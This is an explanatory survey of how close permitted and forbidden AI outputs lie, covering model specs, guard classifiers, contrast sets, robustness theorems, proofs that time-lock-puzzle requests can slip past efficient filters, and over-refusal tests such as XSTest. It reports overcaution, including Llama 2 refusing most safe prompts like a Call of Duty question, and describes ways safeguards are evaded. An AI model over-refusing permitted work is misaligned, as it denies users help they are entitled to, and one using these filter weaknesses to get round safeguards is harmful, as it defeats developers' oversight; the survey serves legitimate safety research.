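# Measuring how small an edit separates permitted from forbidden AI outputs

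## What the gap is and how it can be measured

The gap between permitted and forbidden AI outputs is the size of the smallest change that turns a permitted output into a forbidden one, under a stated measure of distance. Companies that offer AI systems to the public generally permit some outputs and forbid others. An image editor may recolour a stranger's shirt but not undress the stranger, and a chat model may explain why a type of software flaw is dangerous but not write the program that exploits it. The gap can be as small as one word or one patch of pixels, or so large that a person would have to rewrite the whole output before it broke a rule.

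The size of this gap matters to people who build safeguards. If the rules permit one item and forbid another that is nearly identical, a filter has little information to tell them apart, so it will tend either to let forbidden items through or to block permitted ones (over-refusal). A small gap may also help jailbreaks, the prompts that users craft to make a system produce what it would normally refuse. This is hard to test because "small" has no clear meaning until researchers specify what they are comparing and which measure they are using.

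### Rules, refusals and guard models

The division between permitted and forbidden outputs starts as a written document. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it contains hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. Short examples accompany the rules, and most set a compliant response beside a violating one, often on a hard prompt close to the dividing line.

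A document doesn't block anything by itself, so developers train the model to follow it by declining some requests and answering others only in part. They also add guard models, which are separate classifiers that check whether a request or an output breaks the rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies on them heavily for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that stop the model from responding when they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task or output. The product then sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. OpenAI described similar layers of protection in September 2026, as it prepared to release its Astra model. A user therefore receives an output only if the model produces it and no guard model stops it.

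### The policy line and the system's line

The *policy line* is the division that the written rules are meant to draw, and the *system's line* is the one a model or filter actually draws. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" because training lags behind revisions of the document, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and can never cover every situation. It adds that a model may learn to give the right answer in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

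In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured the mismatch by running OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that test 225 separate clauses. A grader model scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passed if the median was 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Many of the failures don't involve danger, since the clauses also cover tone and formatting. For example, one test checks whether a bot that may only write single haiku writes just one. The prompts are also everyday ones, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

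Other developers show a similar mismatch. *SpecEval* (2025) used each company's own model to judge how consistently that company's model followed the company's rules. The consistency scores were 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. Outsiders trying to locate the policy line also do not know which version of the rules a developer used to train a given model, as *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes for OpenAI.

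Some of the mismatch is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that it knows are probably benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The company calls this blocked but permitted material a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company's written categories run from prohibited uses, through high-risk and low-risk "dual use" (work that serves both attackers and defenders), to benign uses such as debugging. Anthropic does not intend the classifiers to block benign uses but expects that they sometimes will. Retraining can shrink the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, while professional dual-use biology stayed blocked.

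A safety margin changes what a tester measures. Suppose a permitted item sits ten edits from the policy line and the developer adds a margin four edits wide, so the filter starts to block after six edits. A tester who edits the item until the filter blocks it will record a gap of six, which is the distance to the system's line, although the policy line is ten edits away. Likewise, a jailbreak that gets the item past the filter at the seventh edit has bypassed the safeguard without producing anything the rules forbid. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported until then as minor ones of roughly this sort, though it had an obvious stake in that judgement.

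### Two requests or two outputs

The gap concerns outputs, but most published tests compare requests. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets on language model safety, published up to December 2024. Of these, 88 use chat-style prompts, 24 use multiple-choice questions and 9 use snippets for the model to complete. In all of these formats, the researcher controls the input and someone may judge the response, but nobody controls how much one response differs from another. Some newer tests draw very fine distinctions, but they also compare inputs. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) includes 57 pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in exactly one word and accompany the same image.

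A prompt's label is a poor guide to whether the response will be harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models answer about 6,000 prompts, then compared each prompt's label with the labels on its responses. The labels agreed on 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

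Part of that disagreement comes from the prompt labels. In two of the four prompt collections, "malicious" means a prompt injection, which is an attempt to override a system's instructions and does not have to ask for anything harmful. By the published counts, those two collections contain more than four fifths of the malicious prompts. So the 50% figure probably overstates how badly careful labels on requests would predict outputs. The variation between models is more reliable evidence because it does not depend on the prompt labels.

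A model can also treat similar requests in opposite ways when they ask for the same output. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for identical technical information in slightly different words. The model answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, so the wording determined whether it gave the information.

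OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 on the safety of the output instead. For safety-related prompts, the reward in the reinforcement-learning stage was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful answer with a safety score of 0 therefore got a reward of 0, while a modestly helpful and fully safe one (0.5 × 1) got 0.5. Borderline answers received safety scores in between, so during training the reward changed more gradually than abruptly between safe and unsafe answers.

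*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard model for responses and evaluates it on six English datasets with 12,347 labelled responses in total. These datasets label each response separately, and a safe response and an unsafe one may have almost nothing in common. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring the gap, because some of its test responses begin safely and then turn unsafe. A good guard model should flag these responses soon after the turn, but not before it. These tests locate the point where a single output becomes unsafe, but they do not measure how small a change would have kept it permitted.

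### Measures of distance

The simplest measure for text is the number of *word edits*, meaning the words someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into another. Turning "The red bus is late" into "The red train is very late" takes one replacement and one insertion, so the distance is 2. Researchers often divide this distance by length to get a normalised edit distance. Dividing by the six words of the longer sentence gives 0.33, while the same 2 edits in a page of 400 words would give 0.005.

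A digital image is a grid of brightness values, so one can subtract one image from another pixel by pixel and combine the differences into a *pixel distance*. The common formulas are called L<sub>p</sub> norms. L<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute differences, L<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L<sub>∞</sub> is the largest absolute difference. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by 1 gives an L<sub>1</sub> of 10,000, an L<sub>2</sub> of 100 and an L<sub>∞</sub> of 1, and nobody would notice the change. Brightening a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 100 gives the same L<sub>1</sub>, but an L<sub>2</sub> of 1,000 and an L<sub>∞</sub> of 100, and the patch is easy to see.

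Text has no equally natural form of subtraction. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) notes that two words can have similar characters and entirely different meanings. Researchers therefore often use the *cosine similarity of learned representations*. A neural network called an encoder converts each text or image into a list of numbers, and is trained to give similar items similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two such lists as arrows and measures the cosine of the angle between them. It is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way.

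Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, use this measure for how close a safe image is to an unsafe one. The result depends on the encoder, which may produce nearly the same list of numbers for two images that any person could tell apart. For text, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports both a score based on normalised edit distance and a cosine similarity, on the grounds that no single distance captures textual similarity.

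Chemists often describe a molecule by listing which structural features it has, such as a ring of six carbon atoms. *Tanimoto similarity* is the number of features that two molecules share, divided by the number of features present in either. If two molecules have 19 features each and share 18, they have 20 distinct features between them, so their similarity is 18/20 = 0.9. In this basic form, every feature counts equally, including any that determines what the molecule does in the body.

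The remaining measure, *work left*, is the time, skill or money that someone with the permitted output still needs to get what the forbidden output would have given them. If a beginner who has read a general article on carpentry needs 12 more hours to produce a full plan for a bookcase, the work left is 12 hours. If the beginner instead has a plan that lacks only the length of one shelf, the work left is two minutes of measuring.

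Companies' rules already use this idea. Yuan and colleagues describe an OpenAI policy based on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a score for "capability gain", meaning how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and a separate score for the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into an attack.

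Work left is also the hardest of these measures to determine, because nobody can calculate it from the two outputs alone. It depends on the person's skill, since an experienced carpenter might need one hour where a beginner needs 12. It also changes over time, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw before any other tool could, it would have counted as severe. The same behaviour would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

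### One pair under several measures

A pair from *XSTEST*, a test suite for over-refusal (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), shows how far the measures can disagree. To "kill a Python process" is to stop a running program written in the Python programming language, so a request for help with it is permitted. Replacing "Python" with "person" and deleting "process" gives "kill a person", and these two word edits change the label to forbidden. A paraphrase such as "terminate the running script" replaces all four words of the original but keeps the permitted label.

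The forbidden request, a threat, is two word edits from the original, and the harmless paraphrase is four. A filter that gave the same verdict to everything within four edits of the original would therefore allow the threat. Reducing the range to fewer than two edits would exclude the threat but also miss the paraphrase. An encoder that captured meaning well would place the paraphrase closer to the original than the threat, though this isn't guaranteed, since the threat keeps the original's opening words.

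Measuring the work left gives a different result again. The answer to the Python question is a line of computing advice, which brings someone who wants to hurt a person no closer to doing so. The two requests have similar wording but call for very different outputs. Confusing the requests is a misreading of a phrase, which is a different fault from failing to separate two outputs that really are alike.

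The distance can also be zero. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs in which an AI agent is about to take exactly the same action, and one outside fact, such as whether a record authorises it, determines whether the action is safe. Any measure that compares only the two actions returns zero. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that constructing a distance that always agrees with the true labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, so a better formula will not fix this problem in general.

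### Contrast sets

Linguists use the term *minimal pair* for two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat". In the study of AI rules, a minimal pair is two items, one permitted and one forbidden, that differ as little as possible. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from pairs to sets and made it a general way to test language models. They were concerned that ordinary test data let models succeed by shortcuts. In one widely used dataset, for instance, the word "cat" almost never appears in examples where one sentence follows from another, so a model can score well by reacting to the word.

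Their definitions apply directly to permitted and forbidden items. Let *x* be an item, called the pivot, *d* a distance function and ε a small radius. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all items *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, each paired with its correct label *y′*. A contrast set is any sample from this set, typically of items whose label differs from the pivot's. A model has *contrast consistency* on a contrast set if it labels every item correctly.

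Consistency is a much stricter standard than accuracy. On a test made of minimal pairs, a filter that blocks everything gets half the items right but never both items in a pair. A filter that decides at random, with even odds, also gets about half the items right, but it gets both items right in only about a quarter of the pairs.

Gardner and colleagues had specialists, usually the people who made the original data, write contrast sets for ten existing datasets. The specialists worked without consulting a model so the edits would not target one model's quirks. Each edit took one to three minutes for most datasets. For each dataset, the researchers then tested a model that was at or near the best of its time.

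| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two images true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
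| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a phrase refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by about 25 percentage points at most (DROP) and under 5 at least (PERSPECTRUM). The fall in consistency is more informative. A model that judged three quarters of the NLVR2 sentences correctly got fewer than a third of the contrast sets entirely right. Greater difficulty explains little of this. When the researchers took four of the tests themselves, with nobody answering items they had written, their scores dropped by between 0.4 and 6.8 points.

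Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A wrong answer proves that the model's line is misplaced near that pivot, but a perfect score proves much less, because nobody can label every nearby item and the model may fail on one that the specialists never wrote. Passing every minimal pair in a test therefore does not show that a filter's line follows the policy line.

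The definition also depends on a distance, which Gardner and colleagues never specified. They left experts to judge what counts as a small change, so the edits vary in size. One of their contrast examples for the order of events replaces a single word, "once", with "before", while the one for film reviews rewrites several phrases. A low score on a contrast set therefore shows that a model makes errors close to the pivot, but not how close. Anyone who wants a figure for the gap has to measure it from the items themselves.

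## What mathematics proves about a small gap

A contrast set can show that a filter makes mistakes close to the policy line, but not whether a better filter could have avoided them. To study that question, mathematicians assume a gap of a known size and work out what a filter could do with it. Most of the proofs come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The proofs also apply to safety filters, because a filter is a classifier with two labels, "permitted" and "forbidden". Most of the experiments use small pictures of digits, animals and vehicles, and the distances measured in them do not carry over to text, code or molecules.

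### Classes that lie far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes *r-separated* if any two items from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. They prove that such classes always have a classifier that labels every item correctly and keeps the same label under any change smaller than *r*. For a set of rules, 2*r* is the smallest gap between a permitted output and a forbidden one. In principle, a filter can therefore ignore every edit smaller than half that gap without making a mistake.

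For two classes the proof takes only a few lines. Give each item *x* the score

*f*(*x*) = [*d*(*x*, forbidden) − *d*(*x*, permitted)] / 2*r*

where *d*(*x*, forbidden) is the distance from *x* to the nearest forbidden item and *d*(*x*, permitted) is the distance to the nearest permitted one. The filter permits *x* if the score is positive and blocks it if the score is negative. A permitted item is at distance 0 from the permitted set and at least 2*r* from the forbidden set, so it scores at least 1. By the same reasoning, a forbidden item scores −1 or lower. Now change the permitted item by an edit of size *s*. Neither distance can change by more than *s*, so the score falls by at most 2*s*/2*r*, which is *s*/*r*. If *s* is smaller than *r*, the score falls by less than 1 and stays positive.

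Suppose the smallest gap is 10, so *r* is 5. An edit of size 4 leaves a permitted item at least 6 away from everything forbidden and at most 4 from something permitted, so its score is at least (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. An edit of size 5 can put the item exactly halfway between a permitted item and a forbidden one, where the score is 0 and the filter has no basis for a decision.

The proof uses only one property of distance, the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route. Distance counted in word edits also has this property, so the theorem covers it, but the theorem offers little help with the pair from XSTEST. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" are two word edits apart, so *r* is 1, and no edit is smaller than one word. The phrase "kill a Python" is one edit from each, so a filter whose label never changed after a one-word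 edit would have to give that phrase both labels.

Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes lie in four standard image collections. They used the L<sub>∞</sub> distance, the largest change to any single pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table compares half the smallest distance with the size of change researchers usually allow an attacker.

| Collection | Contents | Smallest distance between classes | *r* | Usual attack size |
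|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Larger photographs | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

In all four collections, *r* is larger than the usual attack size, by a factor of about 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. With the duplicate pair included, the smallest distance is zero. Restricted ImageNet had similar problems, with three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. Because *r* depends on the single closest pair, one labelling mistake is enough to void the formal guarantee. Two reviewers who labelled the same borderline output differently would have the same effect in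 a collection of permitted and forbidden outputs.

Before 2020, several researchers argued that a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. One well-known argument used an artificial dataset in which any highly accurate classifier is easy to fool. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that dataset overlap, and that the argument works only for attacks at least as large as the distance between the class averages. In the real image datasets they measured, the classes do not overlap.

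### What a reliable filter costs

The filter in the proof needs the distance from a new item to every permitted and forbidden item that could ever occur. Nobody has such a list, so developers train a neural network on examples instead. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained were far less robust than the theorem shows is possible. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labelled 93.8% of new images correctly, but none of them after an attack of the usual size. They also tried adversarial training, which alters the training images with attacks and teaches the network the right labels for the altered versions. Under attack, the resulting network correctly labelled about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones. The best combination of methods in the study reached 52.3% on new images.

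Later networks do better. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.7% on CIFAR-10 against attacks of the same size. The curves they fitted to their training runs level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips.

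A wide gap between permitted and forbidden outputs does not guarantee that a filter of practical size will be robust on new items. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, for some well-separated classes, a moderately large network can be robust on its training examples and still fail on a fixed share of new ones. To remove that failure, the network's size must grow exponentially with the number of values in each input. This holds even for classes that a flat boundary separates. If the items vary in only a few independent ways, say *k* of them, a network whose size is exponential in *k* is enough.

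Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, show more exactly how the gap affects the size of the network required. They consider a network that must label *N* examples correctly, along with every point within a distance μ of each example. The required size depends on the ratio ρ = μ/*r*, where *r* is again half of the smallest distance between classes. If every distance becomes ten times larger, ρ and the required size stay the same.

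When ρ is tiny, the network needs roughly as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) as it would need just to memorise the examples, and this number rises as ρ grows. Kim and colleagues construct a dataset on which the first layer must have at least ρ² × min(*N* − 1, *d*) units, where *N* is the number of examples, *d* is the number of values in each input, and distance is measured in L<sub>2</sub>. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 values) and more than 3,072 examples, the bound is 31 units at ρ = 0.1, 768 at ρ = 0.5 and 2,489 at ρ = 0.9. Above ρ = 1, no network of any size can do the task, because the zones around differently labelled examples overlap.

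A small gap is a problem only if it is small compared with the edits the filter has to ignore. If one pixel separates permitted pictures from forbidden ones and nothing else varies, a very simple filter can check that pixel. Text is much harder to filter because a harmless paraphrase can replace every word, and a filter that ignored all edits of that size would need a ρ far above 1.

These results assume some empty space between the classes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) gives a theorem for classes that run right up to the dividing line and partly overlap. The theorem compares the ideal line, which makes the fewest mistakes on unaltered items, with the robust line, which makes the fewest when an attacker may move each item by up to ε. The robust line stays within a constant times ε of the ideal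 line if the ideal line is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. For ε = 0.01, these bounds are of the order of 0.01 and 0.1. An earlier bound, ε<sup>1/(*d*+2)</sup>, is of the order of 0.99 for an image of 784 pixels (*d* = 784), so it excludes almost nothing.

The theorem means that a filter can tolerate small edits without its line moving far from the policy line. It applies to classifiers of any shape, whereas earlier proofs of a severe conflict between robustness and accuracy used very simple ones. It also requires the balance between the two classes to change at a steady rate on either side of the line.

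The version for finite data is much less useful in practice because the number of examples has to grow like ε<sup>−*Cd*</sup>, with *C* between 1.5 and 3. With 784 pixels (*d* = 784) and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10<sup>1,176</sup> images, ignoring constants. An attacker can still push items within ε of the line to the other side, wherever the line is.

### Filters that ignore too much

So far a failure has meant reacting to an edit that makes no difference. A filter can also ignore an edit that does. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives both failures a common definition, based on the labels that people would assign. For an item *x* with label *y*, let

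*g*(*x*) = min { ‖Δ‖ : people give *x* + Δ a label other than *y* }

where Δ is a change to the item and ‖Δ‖ is its size. Changes that leave the item unrecognisable do not count. This *smallest label-changing edit* is the gap at one particular item, and its lowest value across all the items that people can label is the 2*r* of the separation theorem.

Now suppose that the distance measure does not match the labels perfectly, so that some harmless change to *x* is larger than *g*(*x*). The developer has to choose ε, the largest edit the filter should ignore, and no choice rules out both of two errors. If ε is smaller than *g*(*x*), the filter may react to the harmless change. This is *over-sensitivity*, and for a permitted item it means over-refusal. If ε is larger than *g*(*x*), the filter must give *x* the same verdict as its nearest neighbour across the line. This is *over-invariance*,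 and if *x* is permitted, a forbidden item gets through.

A distance measure that always put items with the same label closer together than items with different labels would remove the dilemma, but building one is as hard as classifying perfectly. Anyone who had such a measure could keep one example of each label and correctly classify every new item by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone who had a perfect classifier could build such a measure by setting the distance to 0 when two items have the same label and to 1 when they do not.

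The experiments behind this argument date from 2020 and use MNIST, then the only image task on which networks were robust to sizeable changes. In one example, changing 20 of an image's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an over-invariant network still labels it a 3. The researchers produced 100 altered digits automatically for each type and size of change, and one of them edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

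With L<sub>∞</sub> changes of size 0.3, 21% of the automated edits and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At size 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. The difference at 0.4 suggests that the automated search misses most label-changing edits, so its success rates are probably lower limits.

Another team had published a network with a mathematical certificate for changes up to 0.4. For 87% of the test digits, no change within that limit could make the network give anything but the correct original label. The proof is sound, but the network kept the original label, as certified, even after the digit had turned into a different one. It therefore matched people's labels on only 60% of the automated examples (63% in the detailed results) and on 12% of the manual ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

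Other defences had the same weakness. On the automated edits of size 0.4 that changed people's labels, an undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time. One defended network, whose developers had reported 60% accuracy under attacks of that size, matched it 8% of the time. All the defended networks matched the new labels less often than the undefended one, and training against larger changes made the problem worse.

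### Why collections of examples overstate the gap

The two papers from 2020 seem to disagree about MNIST. The smallest distance between its classes is 0.737, so *r* is about 0.37, and a classifier that ignores changes of 0.3 should make no mistakes. Yet edits of that size changed the digit people saw in 21% of the automated cases, which would be impossible if 0.737 were the true smallest gap.

This is because the theorem covers every item that can occur, while the measurements cover only the items in a collection. Each successful edit produces two images with different labels, 0.3 apart, so *r* is at most 0.15 across all the images that people can read as digits. That is well under half of the figure from the dataset. It is still above the attack size of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used for MNIST, but networks trained to withstand changes of 0.3 tolerate twice as much as they safely can.

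Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy beyond the datasets. They argue that very close images from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. This argument is reasonable for photographs that nobody has tampered with, but it is less reassuring for a safety filter because some of its users search for the rare cases.

A small artificial task shows how a classifier can be too robust and still do well on its tests. Each item has two features. The first equals +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second equals +1 or −1 and, in cleaned training data, nearly always has the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only the second feature gets almost every test item right, and no change smaller than 1 alters its output. But changing the first feature by slightly more than ½ can reverse the true label, and the classifier's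 output stays the same.

MNIST contains shortcuts of this kind. Its digits are centred and straightened, and the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8, but it would be a poor one in ordinary handwriting. In the 2020 experiments, also training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one. A filter trained on plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests could learn similar shortcuts, such as relying on an alarming word, and its test scores would not reveal them.

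Bartoldson and colleagues later found the same overstatement in CIFAR-10. Under attacks of size 8/255, or about 0.031, their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those images, and 727 no longer fit their original label. About 39% of the 727, or some 280 images, appeared to show a different kind of object, and the rest showed nothing clear. Those 280 had crossed into another class after a change of 0.031, about a seventh of the 0.212 that separates the classes in the dataset.

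Leaving out the images that no longer fit their labels also raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. People would average about 90% on the full set, assuming they get right every image that the network did. The study is small, and its human raters knew its purpose. Still, its results agree with those from MNIST, and it used photographs and an attack size that researchers had long treated as too small to change an image's label.

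### When the filter has less computing power than the model

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that in the worst case no efficient filter can separate harmful from benign material. This limit is unrelated to distance. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in the 1990s to keep messages unreadable until a later time. A first version of the paper appeared in July 2025 as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

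Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that opens only after a set time. Locking a message inside is quick, but opening the box takes a long chain of calculations. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers does not help. Until someone has done that work, a suitably designed puzzle is indistinguishable from random digits.

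Ball and colleagues show that when a model has enough time to open these puzzles but its filter must decide much faster, an ordinary-looking request can, in principle, carry a forbidden one in locked form. If the filter could tell such requests from harmless ones, it could also tell a puzzle from random digits without doing the computation needed to solve it, which contradicts the definition of a time-lock puzzle. The filter must therefore block both kinds of request at almost the same rate.

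A second theorem covers filters on outputs. It allows the filter more computing time than the model, but assumes that an output's harm becomes apparent only through its consequences, and that working those out takes more computation than the filter can perform. Under that assumption, a model can exist whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. Ball and colleagues note that the assumption is essential, because an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise from the output itself.

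Neither proof depends on the size of the gap. The argument about requests works for any definition of "harmful" and "benign". Even if a developer forbade only things very far from everything permitted, a locked request would still look like a permitted one. A cleverer distance measure would not help, because any measure the filter had time to calculate could itself serve as a filter, and the theorem rules out all such filters. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that judging outputs one at a time has a further limit, because someone with the right knowledge can assemble a forbidden whole from pieces that are each permitted.

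How much this matters for ordinary filters depends on the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is substantially weaker than the model (or, for outputs, weaker than whoever uses them) and has no access to the model's internal workings. The theorem proves only that *some* model defeats every such filter, and Ball and colleagues construct that model for the purpose. They argue that one counterexample is enough, because an outside regulator without access to a model's internals would need a filter that works for every model.

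Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the result means developers cannot make models safe from outside without understanding how they work inside. That follows from the proof if "safe" means guaranteed to be safe. The proof does not show that filters fail often, or that they fail at all on the requests most people send. Ball and colleagues also ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, with no puzzle involved, through two small guard models. One let 34% through and the other 79%. Better training might remove many of these errors, so they are weak evidence for a limit that no training can overcome.

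Developers can also use filters that fall outside the assumptions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four filter systems on their robustness to attacks by human testers, the computation they need and how often they refuse real users. The version built for production starts with a linear probe, a small calculation on the model's own internal activity. Its second stage is a classifier that reads the conversation. This version was the most robust of the four and used the least computation, with an acceptable refusal rate in its first week of live traffic. The theorem for external filters does not cover the probe, because the probe has access to the model's internals. The comparison shows that a filter that uses less computation is not necessarily weaker in everyday use, but it does not establish how these filters perform in the worst case.

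## Tests that change a few words of a request

The theorems start from a gap of known size, whereas researchers who test language models usually start from the wording. They take a request that a model should answer, change a few words so that the model should refuse it, and record the model's response to each version. The method takes few resources and works on any model that accepts text.

### XSTest in 2023

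XSTest, the source of the example about killing a Python process, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, each a single question in English. There are ten types of safe prompt, with 25 prompts in each. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech. Others put an alarming verb in a harmless setting such as a video game, ask for a definition, or ask about the private details of a fictional character. For each safe prompt, Röttger and colleagues wrote a clearly unsafe counterpart, changing as little as they could. There are only 200 unsafe prompts because, in four of the ten types, each one is the counterpart of two safe prompts.

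The researchers labelled the responses by hand. A program that looked for stock phrases had counted GPT-4's answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with "I'm sorry". The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused outright, then the share it refused in part. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer puts before the user's text.

| Model | Safe prompts refused (%) | Unsafe prompts refused (%) |
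|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2 | 97.5 + 2 |

Llama 2 with its original prompt never fully complied with an unsafe request, but it fully answered only about 40% of the safe ones. It did worst on requests made safe by their setting, refusing 24 of the 25 outright and the other in part. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it recognised that the question was about a game but still replied that it could not explain how to harm anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". Most of GPT-4's mistakes were on privacy questions about fictional characters, 52% of which it refused.

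Röttger and colleagues attribute these errors to *lexical overfitting*, in which a model learns to react to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse any request containing the word. A lack of general ability doesn't explain the errors well, since the Llama 2 model was ten times the size of the Mistral one and refused far more safe prompts. The researchers could not check their explanation because neither company had published its training data.

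### Newer models and newer tests

Models from 2026 make fewer of these mistakes, though the rate still depends on the system prompt. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a version of Qwen3.5-27B with extra safety training refused between 3.6% and 9.2% of XSTest's safe prompts across different system prompts. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports 13.6% for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. That rose to 23.6% when the system prompt required the model to name the people affected and admit uncertainty before answering. The same instruction made no significant difference to two Claude models and a Grok model.

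OR-Bench is newer and much larger than XSTest. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), its hard subset has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's own moderation classified as safe, and a separate subset has 655 toxic prompts. The two subsets do not form minimal pairs, so OR-Bench is somewhat less precise than XSTest.

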